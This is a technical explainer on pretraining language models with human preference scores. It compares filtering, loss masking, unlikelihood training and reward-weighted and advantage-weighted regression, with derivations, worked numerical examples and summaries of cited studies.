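# Using human preference scores in the pretraining loss of language models

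## Likelihood training and where preference scores come in

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers pretrain one by running a neural network over billions or trillions of words, mostly from the web, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts those words well. Web text contains insults, home addresses, falsehoods and bad code, and a model that predicts such text well can also produce it. Pretraining with preference scores is a group of methods in which a developer scores the training text for how acceptable people would find it, then uses the scores in the loss (the quantity that training reduces) so that acceptable and unacceptable text affect the parameters differently.

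Human preferences usually come in after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe three stages: pretraining, then instruction tuning on sample tasks and answers, then an alignment stage that uses people's choices between two candidate answers. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argued for starting earlier, on the grounds that large models are resistant to forgetting their training data and that safety filters on top of a finished model still miss a lot. They compared five objectives with standard pretraining on toxicity, private data and code style. Later papers still start from this comparison, although it used a model with 124 million parameters, while GPT-3, their reference point, had 175 billion.

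### What the standard loss rewards

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, after the phrase "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the training text. The loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all positions. This is the same as raising the probability of the training text, so the method is called maximum likelihood estimation (MLE).

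Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 3 does as well as one that chooses evenly among three tokens each time. Lower is better, though Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing the perplexities of models that split text into tokens differently.

The loss can never reach zero, because language is not fully predictable. What remains above the floor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution $q$ lies from the distribution $p$ of the data:

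$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

An example shows how the three quantities fit together. Put an insult in place of the textbook's fourth word, and suppose that a corpus continues the phrase with the four words in the shares given in the first column of numbers. (These shares, and the last column, are invented.)

| Next word | Share in the corpus | Textbook's model | Model that mutes the insult |
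|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| your | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| (an insult) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average loss | 1.089 (the floor) | 1.157 | 1.233 |
| KL divergence from the corpus | 0 | 0.068 | 0.144 |
| Perplexity | 2.97 | 3.18 | 3.43 |

The muting model keeps the three harmless words in exactly the right proportions to one another, but it produces the insult once in a hundred times instead of the corpus's once in ten. Its KL divergence is twice that of the textbook's model, so it is worse by the standard loss, even though the textbook's model has all four probabilities wrong.

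Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, prove that minimising the cross-entropy loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from data to model, and that a model family rich enough to contain the true distribution recovers it exactly at the minimum. Only the frequency of a text matters in the proof, whether it is an insult, a phone number or a recipe. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that as long as the training text may contain things that people would not want a model to write, the likelihood objective is misaligned with their preferences, however well the training goes. The harm can be less obvious than a slur, and Korbak and colleagues point out that a model prompted with sloppy code is likely to continue with sloppy code, even when the programmer wants something better.

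The direction of the KL divergence matters for several of the methods that depart from likelihood. The divergence from data to model, used above, penalises omission and becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything that occurs in the data. The divergence from model to data stays finite in that case, but becomes infinite if the model can produce text that never occurs in the data. Pretraining uses the data-to-model direction, which is practical because a developer can estimate it from samples of text alone. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of the alignment stage, uses the opposite direction and requires the model to generate text during training.

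Developers already shape what a model imitates, but mostly by choosing its training text. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) observes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same maximum-likelihood rule and differ mainly in their data. Baptista and colleagues add that curating web text, such as by removing harmful material and duplicates, shifts the data distribution. Filtering therefore changes the $p$ that the model copies but not the objective. The other methods keep the text and change how it counts in training.

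### Where the scores come from

All of these methods need a number for each piece of text, called a score or reward and written as $R$. People can't read and rate trillions of words, so a program has to produce the scores.

One kind of program is a trained classifier. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, a neural network trained on a large set of rated online comments, and set $R$ to minus its predicted probability of toxicity. This score reflects human judgment indirectly. According to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, annotators marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and somewhat likely to drive a reader out of the discussion. The classifier learned to predict those marks, but it also learned some shortcuts. Detoxify is likely to flag a comment that contains swearing, whatever its tone. Jurafsky and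 Martin report that toxicity classifiers also mistakenly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English. A loss that uses such scores will teach a model to avoid the dialect as well as the abuse.

Classifiers can also become unavailable. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bye Bye Perspective API* how toxicity research came to depend on Perspective API, a single proprietary scoring service that was the de facto standard. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun an experiment that used it and get the same scores.

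A score can also come from fixed rules. For code, Korbak and colleagues ran pycodestyle, a tool that checks Python files against the PEP8 style guide, and set $R$ to minus the number of violations per character. For private data, they ran Scrubadub, which finds details such as email addresses and card numbers by pattern matching and uses a small trained model to spot the names of people, places and organisations. Rules are easy to run and give repeatable scores, but those scores can be far from human preferences. PEP8 penalises stray spaces that may have no effect on how the code runs, and it doesn't check whether the program is correct.

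The remaining source is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It assigns each answer a number so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people prefer. In the Bradley–Terry model, which *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes as the common assumption, equal numbers mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Of the sources, a reward model comes closest to measuring human preferences, and it suits qualities such as helpfulness for which nobody can write down a rule. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a reward is a scalar modelling device and not the same thing as human values. Applying a reward model to pretraining data is also an extrapolation, because it learns from answers to prompts and most web pages are not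 answers to anything.

None of the three tasks in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* used a reward model of this kind. The "human preferences" in the title are scores from a toxicity classifier, a private-data detector and a style checker, which stand in for people's judgments. This is a reasonable way to test losses, since a loss uses only the score, whatever its source. But the results measure how well each loss trains a model to get high scores. Whether people would like the model's output depends on how well the scorer reflects their preferences.

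### Documents, segments and tokens

A developer must also decide how much text each score should cover. Scoring whole documents is simplest, and ordinary data filtering does this, but the average can hide a bad sentence. If one sentence on a fifty-sentence page has a toxicity of 0.9 and the rest have 0.01, the average is 0.028, which passes almost any threshold. A threshold strict enough to exclude the page would also discard forty-nine good sentences.

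Korbak and colleagues scored segments (sentences of prose or lines of code) and averaged the scores only when a method needed one for the whole document. They did this partly because Detoxify was trained on short comments, so it was suited to judging short passages. Scoring segments also causes problems, because a segment's acceptability often depends on the text before it. For example, whether a line of Python violates PEP8 can depend on the lines above it.

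The finest-grained scores apply to single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, motivate token-level scores with the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few French words. If a model can learn from fragments that small, a filter that works on whole documents has to discard a lot of good text to catch them. Rathi and Radford trained classifiers to label individual tokens. Token labels don't always carry token-level information. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, gave each token the label that a toxicity classifier assigned to its whole sentence, so a harmless "the" in a toxic sentence counted as toxic.

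### What a loss can do with a score

The methods differ in what happens to text that scores badly.

- Score-based filtering drops every document whose score falls below a threshold and trains on the rest in the ordinary way.
- Loss masking keeps a low-scoring token in the context, where it still helps to predict what follows, but does not train the model to predict the token itself.
- The unlikelihood loss trains as usual on acceptable text and actively lowers the probability of the tokens in unacceptable text.
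- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains on all the text, with a weight on each segment that grows exponentially with its reward.
- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) does the same after subtracting a learned estimate of the expected reward, so that a segment gains weight only by beating expectations.
- Conditional training places a good or bad label before each segment, trains on labels and text together, and supplies the good label when the model later generates text.
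- Distribution matching defines a target in which high-scoring text is more probable than in the data or in an existing model, and trains towards that target; Korbak treats reward maximisation with a KL penalty as a special case of it.

### Gain, cost and the Pareto frontier

Every comparison of these losses involves both a gain in alignment and a loss of capability. Korbak and colleagues measured the gain with a misalignment score. They sampled text from the finished model, scored it, and averaged the negated rewards, so a lower number means less of the unwanted behaviour. They used the same scorer that had supplied the rewards during training. A model that had only learned to write offensive text that the Detoxify classifier missed would therefore look as good as one that had stopped being offensive. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling their training text with one classifier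 and judging the model's output with another, Perspective API.

A misalignment score also depends on how the experimenter samples from the model. Korbak and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the most likely words. In the example above, a model that had copied the corpus perfectly would produce the insult in just under 6% of continuations at that temperature, instead of 10%. Scores from studies with different sampling settings are therefore not comparable, even when the scorer is the same.

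The damage is harder to measure, because the obvious measure, perplexity on held-out text (text kept out of training), varies with the text. In the nine cases out of ten where the example corpus continues politely, the muting model's loss is 0.095 per token lower than that of a perfect copy of the corpus. In the tenth case, its loss is 2.30 higher. The same model will therefore appear improved when tested on clean text and damaged when tested on raw web text. Part of the damage does not depend on what the scores mean. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that even randomly shuffled weights raised the loss on held-out human answers.

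Other measures have their own biases. Korbak and colleagues used the KL divergence from GPT-3 to the model under test, and noted that it favours models trained as GPT-3 was, with plain likelihood. Rathi and Radford, who wanted their models to be bad at medicine and good at everything else, noted that raw cross-entropy overstates how well loss masking works, because masking acts directly on the tokens that the metric counts. They added multiple-choice and free-response questions for their largest models. Such benchmarks measure something closer to what people mean by capability, but very small models score too poorly on many of them to show a difference.

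Because one method rarely does best on both alignment and capability, the studies report a Pareto frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. If two methods both halve the misalignment score but only one greatly reduces capability, that one is off the frontier. If it instead cuts the misalignment score to a tenth, both are on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much capability a developer will give up. Being on the frontier doesn't show that a method improves alignment, since the most capable method in a comparison is always on it. Adding another method to the comparison can also take others off the frontier. The axes differ between papers too, so a method that is Pareto-optimal in one may not be in another. Wang and colleagues plot how much toxic text a model generates against how well it recognises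 toxicity, while Rathi and Radford plot the loss on medical text against the loss on neighbouring subjects such as biology.

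## What filtering, masking and unlikelihood teach the model

Filtering, loss masking and the unlikelihood loss use a score only to decide whether text is acceptable, while reward-weighted regression also uses the size of the score. The first three differ in what they do with unacceptable text, which is easiest to see at a single position in the training text where a classifier has marked the next token as bad.

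At each position the model computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A training step moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that logit. We call this movement the push on the logit. Below, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the marked token, and $d$ denotes shares in the corpus. As the token's logit rises, $\log p$ rises at the rate $1-p$ and $p$ rises at the rate $p(1-p)$. All the pushes that follow can be worked out from these two rates.

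### The push on a marked token

The likelihood loss is $-\log p$, so it pushes the marked token's logit up by $1-p$. Masking sets the loss at this position to zero, so it doesn't push the logit. The unlikelihood loss is $-\log(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)/(1-p) = p$, so it pushes the logit down by $p$. Gradient ascent, a cruder way of training against a text, reverses the sign of the likelihood loss and pushes the logit down by $1-p$.

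| Loss at the marked token | Formula | Push on its logit | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | $-\log p$ | $+(1-p)$ | +0.4 | +0.999 |
| Masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood | $-\log(1-p)$ | $-p$ | −0.6 | −0.001 |
| Gradient ascent | $\log p$ | $-(1-p)$ | −0.4 | −0.999 |

The unlikelihood loss also raises the logit of each other token $j$ by $p\,p_j/(1-p)$. These increases add up to $p$, the amount by which the marked token's logit falls, and they are proportional to the probabilities the model already gave those tokens. The loss contains no information about which token would have been better.

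For a whole document, Wang and colleagues write masking and unlikelihood as one formula, in which the label $l_i$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other:

$$L(x)=-\sum_i\Big[(1-l_i)\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})+l_i\,f(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

Setting $f=0$ gives masking, and setting $f=\log(1-p(x_i\mid x_{<i}))$ gives unlikelihood. When a sentence or line of code had a reward at or below a threshold $t$, Korbak and colleagues marked all of its tokens. They multiplied the unlikelihood term by a tuned coefficient $\alpha$.

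Their filtering objective works on the document as a whole:

$$L_{\text{filter}}(x)=\begin{cases}-\log p(x) & \text{if the average reward of } x \text{ is above } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Filtering accepts or rejects whole documents, so the model learns nothing from the good tokens in a rejected document and is trained to make the bad tokens in an accepted document more likely. Korbak and colleagues discarded the rejected documents and trained on the remaining ones several times, so that every method trained on the same number of tokens.

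### Why it matters that the push fades

Gradient ascent and unlikelihood look similar when the marked token is probable, but they differ once it becomes rare. Suppose that each training step changes only the marked token's logit, by the size of the push. Gradient ascent then takes the token's probability from 0.1 to below 0.001 in five steps, while unlikelihood needs about a thousand. After a thousand steps, gradient ascent has lowered the logit by about a thousand and the probability to below 10^-400. The token was harmless long before that, and in a real network each further step also disturbs parameters that the model uses for other things.

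The evidence that gradient ascent does damage comes from unlearning, where developers try to make a finished model forget part of its training data. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent by itself to make a model forget invented biographies. The model's performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They attribute this to gradient ascent changing the model's output by a fixed amount per step, however much the model has already forgotten. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that weights and gradients can grow without bound in a simple feed-forward network under gradient ascent. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) left plain gradient ascent out of a comparison of 14 unlearning methods because it doesn't converge, but describes a version combined with ordinary training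 on other text that does. Pretraining always includes plenty of ordinary text, so gradient ascent might do less harm there than in unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was a loss with a lower limit. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less likely than it was under the original model. Unlikelihood's gradient has the same form, with a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This weight is 1.5 at $p=0.6$ and about 0.001 at $p=0.001$. The unlikelihood loss also has a lower limit of zero, which it reaches at $p=0$.

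### Where the unlikelihood loss came from

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to reduce repetition in generated text. They first trained a model on Wikipedia articles with the ordinary likelihood loss and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable next word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. They attributed the repetition to the likelihood objective and added a second term that lowered the probability of words already in the passage, except the word that actually came next. Repeats fell to 28%.

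*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2020) then describes training the model briefly on its own continuations, penalising the words in any repeated run. This reduced repeats to 1.3% with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once while generating text. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7, and crowdworkers preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's in 41 of 50 comparisons.

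In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2020) applied unlikelihood training to chatbots. They used it to reduce repetition, copying and overused words, as well as replies that contradicted what the speaker had said earlier, such as "I love running" from someone who had just said they didn't like it. To reduce contradictions they needed labelled examples, and they trained with likelihood on the consistent replies and with unlikelihood on every token of the contradictory ones. The original model gave a consistent but neutral reply a higher probability than a contradictory one only 18% of the time. After training, it did so 78% of the time, and perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose from 11.4 to 11.9.

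Pretraining with preference scores inherited this second use. In the first, Welleck and colleagues penalised words that the corpus did not have at a given position, while a likelihood term trained the model towards the word that it did have there. In their analysis, the total push on a penalised word is $-(1+\alpha)p$, of which $-p$ comes from the likelihood term. Li and colleagues, and later Korbak and colleagues, penalised the corpus's own words with no likelihood term at those positions, so the model has to learn from other text what to write instead.

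### What the losses teach with unlimited data

Suppose that the model has unlimited data and can represent any distribution, so that it can fit every context separately. In a context $c$, let $d(x\mid c)$ be the share of the corpus in which token $x$ comes next, and let $k(x\mid c)$ be the chance that the classifier leaves $x$ unmarked there. The average masked loss in this context is

$$-\sum_x d(x\mid c)\,k(x\mid c)\,\log p(x\mid c)$$

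This is a cross-entropy loss in which $d\times k$ takes the place of the corpus shares. It reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities match $d\times k$, scaled to add up to one:

$$p^{*}(x\mid c)=\frac{d(x\mid c)\,k(x\mid c)}{\sum_y d(y\mid c)\,k(y\mid c)}$$

In the earlier example, the corpus shares were 0.60 for "all", 0.20 for "the", 0.10 for "your" and 0.10 for the insult. If the classifier always marks the insult, masking gives probabilities of 0.667, 0.222, 0.111 and zero. The insult loses all its probability although no term in the loss penalises it. If the classifier marks the insult only half the time, the insult keeps a probability of 0.053.

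Masking applies no push where the insult itself occurs, but the other continuations of the same context still push its probability down. When the corpus continues with another word, the likelihood loss pushes the insult's logit down by $p$, the insult's current probability, which is the same push that unlikelihood would apply. Under ordinary training, the insult's probability settles at 0.1 because the pushes balance there. Out of ten visits to this context, one pushes its logit up by 0.9 and nine push it down by 0.1 each. Masking removes the upward push and leaves the nine downward ones, which shrink as the probability falls, so the insult disappears gradually.

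An experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. They fine-tuned a model of about a billion parameters on biographical answers about invented authors, masking the loss on the authors' names. Before fine-tuning, the model used a name in 57.5% of its answers, mostly by copying it from the question. After fine-tuning, the rate was 34.3% with the ordinary loss, 4.1% with masking and 1.5% with unlikelihood. The model trained with masking wrote "she" or "he" instead, or left the subject out.

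When the labels cover whole sentences, $k$ depends on how a sentence will end. An opening word such as "You" loses some probability if many of the sentences it begins turn abusive. Multiplying the ideal probabilities of the words in a sentence cancels these factors from one word to the next and gives the sentence's share of all acceptable continuations of the same context. So an ideal model with sentence-level masking never writes a marked sentence, and writes the others in the right proportions.

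The formula also holds for filtering if $k$ is the chance that the whole document will pass the threshold, given the text so far. The ideal filtered model reproduces the documents that pass, so it produces insults as often as they appear in those documents.

Unlikelihood has the same ideal optimum as masking when the classifier marks every bad token and no good ones. Every update to a bad token's logit then lowers it, so the token's probability goes to zero for any positive $\alpha$, while the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. In this case, the penalty changes only how fast the model reaches the optimum.

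### When the classifier is wrong

Real classifiers make mistakes, and then the optimum does depend on the loss. Consider one token with a share $d$ of the corpus in some context, and suppose that the classifier marks a fraction $m$ of its occurrences and none of the other tokens. The token settles where the pushes on its logit cancel out. Unmarked occurrences push it up, marked ones push it down with strength $\alpha$, and occurrences of other tokens push it down too. Solving for the balance gives

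$$p^{*}=\frac{d(1-m)}{d(1-m)+\alpha\,d\,m+(1-d)}$$

Masking is the case $\alpha=0$. With $\alpha=1$ the denominator is 1, so unlikelihood gives the token $d(1-m)$. Each row in the table is an invented case.

| Token | Share in the corpus | Fraction marked | Masking | Unlikelihood (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless word, almost certain here | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.891 |
| Insult, rare here | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
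| Insult, very likely here | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.090 |

In the first row the classifier wrongly marks a harmless word one time in ten. Masking hardly changes the word's probability, because the other nine occurrences still train the model to predict it. Under unlikelihood its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.891, and the combined probability of all the wrong words rises from 1% to almost 11%. At a probability of 0.99, one false positive pushes the logit down by 0.99, while an ordinary occurrence pushes it up by only 0.01, so it takes 99 ordinary occurrences to make up for one mistake. Unlikelihood pushes hardest against the words the model predicts most confidently, which are often harmless ones like "of" and "the".

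Sentence-level labels constantly mark words that have no bearing on whether the sentence is abusive. After "a lot", the next word is nearly always "of", in abusive and harmless sentences alike. If one such sentence in ten is abusive, the classifier marks "of" one time in ten, and it marks the rare alternatives at the same rate. Masking then leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the corpus and only discards some of the data. In general, masking a random tenth of all tokens does not change the ideal optimum.

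Unlikelihood does better in the last row. After an abusive lead-in, the corpus continues with the insult nine times in ten, and the classifier misses one in ten of those insults. Masking leaves the insult with a probability of almost a half, because the missed insults make up nearly half of the unmarked text in that context. Unlikelihood lowers the probability to 0.09. So which loss does better depends on whether the classifier's misses or its false alarms fall on the more predictable words. A smaller $\alpha$ is a compromise. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of the harmless word in the first row stays at 0.978.

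Wang and colleagues applied unlikelihood only to sentences that the classifier scored above 0.99 for toxicity, and masked the rest that scored above 0.0001. When they also penalised these doubtful sentences, the model got slightly worse.

### Why real models depart from the ideal

The ideal optimum is defined separately for each context. A real model uses the same parameters in every context and rarely sees the same long context twice, so what it learns in one context carries over to others. This generalization makes language models useful, but it also means that neither loss can confine its effect to the marked text.

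Some words are bad only in certain contexts. For example, a classifier may mark a slur in an abusive comment but not in a court report that quotes it. Training on the court report makes the model more likely to write the slur, and some of that effect will carry over to contexts that resemble the comment. Under masking, only ordinary text in similar contexts counters this effect, by training the model to predict other words. Unlikelihood training directly lowers the slur's probability in the comment, but it can also lower the probability of harmless text that resembles the bad text. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why their unlikelihood model predicted non-toxic Reddit comments less well.

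In the middle of a bad sentence, the ideal optimum may not exist. If everything that follows some phrase in the corpus belongs to a marked sentence, $k$ is zero for every next token, and the masking formula divides zero by zero. The masked loss is then the same for every continuation, so the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from other contexts. Unlikelihood does constrain the model there, but its loss is zero for any distribution that avoids all the tokens that came next in the corpus, so a model can minimise it by writing nonsense. The missing likelihood term, which Welleck and colleagues had at every position, would have helped here.

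The effect of masking also depends on the model's starting weights. A model that starts with random weights gives every token a tiny probability, and masking never raises it. If the model is already trained, it starts with whatever probability it had learned to give the bad text, and masking relies on ordinary text to lower it.

### What masking keeps and deletion loses

A masked token stays in the context, so the model can still learn from it. Suppose the loss is masked on "idiot" in the sentence "He called her an idiot, so she left the room". The word is still in the input when the model predicts "she left the room", and training on those later words changes the model's internal representation of "idiot" in ways that help predict them. The model can therefore learn what an insult is and how people react to one. Dropping the document would lose this, and cutting out only the word would leave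 a broken sentence.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment with the invented authors, a model trained with the names masked learned to attach facts to names that it almost never wrote. According to a judge model, it answered 20.8% of questions about the authors fully correctly, compared with 3.5% before training and 28.2% after ordinary training on the full answers. Masking may explain some of the gap between the two training methods, though the experiment used a small model and a few hundred question-and-answer pairs.

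Whether a developer wants the model to have this knowledge depends on the aim. A content moderation model needs to recognise abuse. Rathi and Radford, however, were trying to keep medical knowledge out, and the representations that form around masked tokens let the model learn some of it. They therefore tried replacing each medical token with a neutral placeholder in addition to masking its loss. The placeholder stops the model from seeing the word, but the model then has to learn the remaining words from text that makes less sense.

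## Weighting text by its reward

Unlike masking and filtering, reward-weighted regression (RWR) and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) can treat a sentence with a toxicity of 0.4 differently from one with 0.9, even if both are above the toxicity threshold. They multiply a segment's likelihood loss by a weight $w$ that is always positive, so training on a bad sentence still raises the logits of its tokens, in proportion to $w(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. The sentence becomes rarer in the model's output only because better-scoring text in the same context has a larger weight.

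### Two methods from robot control

Peters and Schaal (2007) developed RWR for robot arms in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. A person usually specifies an arm's task as a path for the hand, but the motors act on the joints. Operational space control computes the motor commands from a model of the robot's masses and forces, and small errors in that model can make the system unstable. Peters and Schaal wanted the robot to learn the commands from its own movements instead.

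Peters and Schaal treated this as a regression problem. The robot moves about at random, records its commands and the accelerations that followed, and fits a function from the desired acceleration to the command. The fit is difficult because many commands produce the same acceleration. They therefore gave each recorded command a penalty $r$, which grows with its squared distance from a nominal command, and weighted it in the regression by $\tau e^{-\tau r}$, so that commands with small penalties have the most influence on the fit. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight in about two hours of training, with commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. An arm with seven joints tracked its path almost as well after about six hours, though its commands were further from the optimum.

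Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, had a different problem. They worked with simulated bodies, including a humanoid that learned a spinning kick, and wanted a reinforcement learning algorithm that was as simple as supervised learning and could reuse old experience. The simplest existing algorithms were unstable and needed fresh trials after nearly every update. AWR stores past trials in a buffer and alternates between two regressions. One fits a value function $V(s)$, which estimates the total future reward from a state $s$. The other fits the policy, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, to the actions in the buffer, with the weight

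$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

The difference $R-V(s)$ is the advantage, or how much better an action turned out than usual for that state. AWR was competitive with established algorithms on standard benchmarks. When learning from a fixed dataset with no new trials, the setting closest to pretraining, it also beat most algorithms designed to reuse old data.

### The two losses on text

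To carry these methods over to language, Korbak and colleagues treated the preceding text as the state and the next piece of text as the action. The people who wrote the corpus take the place of the policy that generated the data. With $x^i$ for the $i$-th segment of a document and $x^{<i}$ for everything before it, the RWR loss is

$$L_{\text{RWR}}(x)=-\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta}\,\log p(x^i\mid x^{<i})$$

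AWR works token by token. Writing $x^i_j$ for the $j$-th token of segment $i$ and $c$ for all the text before that token, the loss is

$$L_{\text{AWR}}(x)=-\alpha\sum_{i,j} e^{(R(x^i)-V(x^i_j))/\beta}\,\log p(x^i_j\mid c)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\big(V(x^i_j)-R(x^i)\big)^2$$

The first term is weighted likelihood. The second trains $V$ to predict the reward of the segment that contains the token. The coefficient $\alpha$ balances the two terms and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the unlikelihood loss. Korbak and colleagues computed $V$ with a single extra linear layer on top of the language model, so the two tasks share nearly all their parameters.

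Peng and colleagues ran their two regressions as separate steps, and the joint formula has the same effect only if the program treats the weight as a constant. Otherwise, because the weight multiplies a quantity that is never negative, the optimiser could lower the first term by raising $V$ until the weight approached zero. trlX, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, keeps the weight constant in a similar loss by switching off gradient tracking while it computes the weight.

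### The target that weighting teaches

Suppose that the corpus is fixed, that a text $x$ makes up a share $d(x)$ of it, and that the model can represent any distribution. The average weighted loss is

$$L=-\sum_x d(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}\,\log p(x)$$

The products $d(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$ don't add up to one. Let $Z$ be their sum, and divide each of them by it:

$$q(x)=\frac{d(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y d(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

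The loss is then $-Z\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$. Training can't change $Z$, which depends on the data, the rewards and $\beta$ but not on the model. The rest is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with $q$ in place of the corpus, so the loss is lowest when $p=q$. This $q$, the reward-tilted target, is the data distribution times $e^{R/\beta}$, scaled to sum to one.

When the weights apply to segments, the same argument holds separately for each preceding text, which has its own $Z$. Every token in a segment has the weight of the whole segment, so a token's target probability is proportional to how often it comes next in the corpus times the average weight of the segments that continue from it. This is the masking formula with the average weight in place of $k$, the chance that the classifier leaves a token unmarked. The factors again cancel from one token to the next, so an ideal model writes complete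 segments in proportion to $d\,e^{R/\beta}$.

Masking and filtering give acceptable text a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, so $q$ is the corpus with the bad text removed and everything else scaled up. Masking gives zero weight to a segment but keeps it in the context of what follows, while filtering gives zero weight to every segment of a document. RWR's exponential weight never reaches zero, so it never removes any text completely.

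### An example with 2% bad sentences

Suppose that 2% of the sentences in a corpus have $R=-1$, the lowest reward that a toxicity classifier can give, and the rest have $R=0$. With $\beta=1$, a bad sentence has a weight of $e^{-1}=0.368$ and a good one has a weight of 1. The share of bad sentences in the target is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.368}{0.02\times0.368+0.98\times1}=0.00745$$

or about 0.75%. Perfect training, with unlimited data and a model of unlimited size, would make bad sentences 2.7 times rarer and no more. The rewards can't go below $-1$, so no sentence, however vile, can have a weight below 0.37.

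The remaining bad sentences matter more in long documents. If sentences were independent, 64% of fifty-sentence documents in the corpus would contain at least one bad sentence, as would 31% of those written by the ideal model.

Weighting helps even less where bad text is common. If the corpus follows an opening with a bad sentence 90% of the time, the ideal model still does so 77% of the time. Masking with a perfect classifier would leave no bad sentences in either case. A hostile prompt should therefore easily provoke an RWR model, because weighting changes the odds of bad text by a fixed factor and the prompt can change them by much more.

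More passes over the corpus don't help, because the weights and the target stay the same. In its original setting, RWR collects new actions from the improved policy in each round, so the tilts compound. Five rounds at $\beta=1$ would reduce the 2% to 0.014%. To get the same effect, a language model would have to train on its own samples.

The floor comes from the exponential and from $\beta$, and other weights would avoid it. Peters and Schaal chose an exponential because their costs had no upper limit and their method needed positive weights that preserve the order of the rewards. They note that linear rescaling is enough when rewards are bounded. A toxicity score is bounded, so a developer could use $1+R$ as the weight, which is the classifier's probability that the sentence is harmless. A sentence with $R=-1$ would then have a weight of 0, and one with $R=-0.5$ would have a weight of 0.5.

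### What β does

Peng and colleagues look for the policy with the highest expected advantage among those within a fixed KL divergence of the policy that produced the data. The solution is the tilted distribution, and $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier on the KL constraint. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the corpus, so it follows the reward less.

In the 2% example, a smaller $\beta$ quickly reduces the weight of the bad sentences to almost zero, but it also lowers the weight of sentences that the classifier scores as only slightly toxic, such as one with a score of 0.1.

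| β | Weight at R = −1 | Bad sentences in the target | Weight at R = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 1.81% | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.75% | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.28% | 0.819 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.014% | 0.607 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0001% | 0.368 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the method nearly masks the worst sentences, but it also cuts the weight of slightly suspect ones by almost two thirds. Some of these will be harmless sentences that contain swearing or dialect. A threshold would instead give the same weight to everything that passes. As $\beta$ falls further, the weights concentrate on the highest-scoring text, and small differences between acceptable sentences, which may be classifier noise, start to determine what the model learns.

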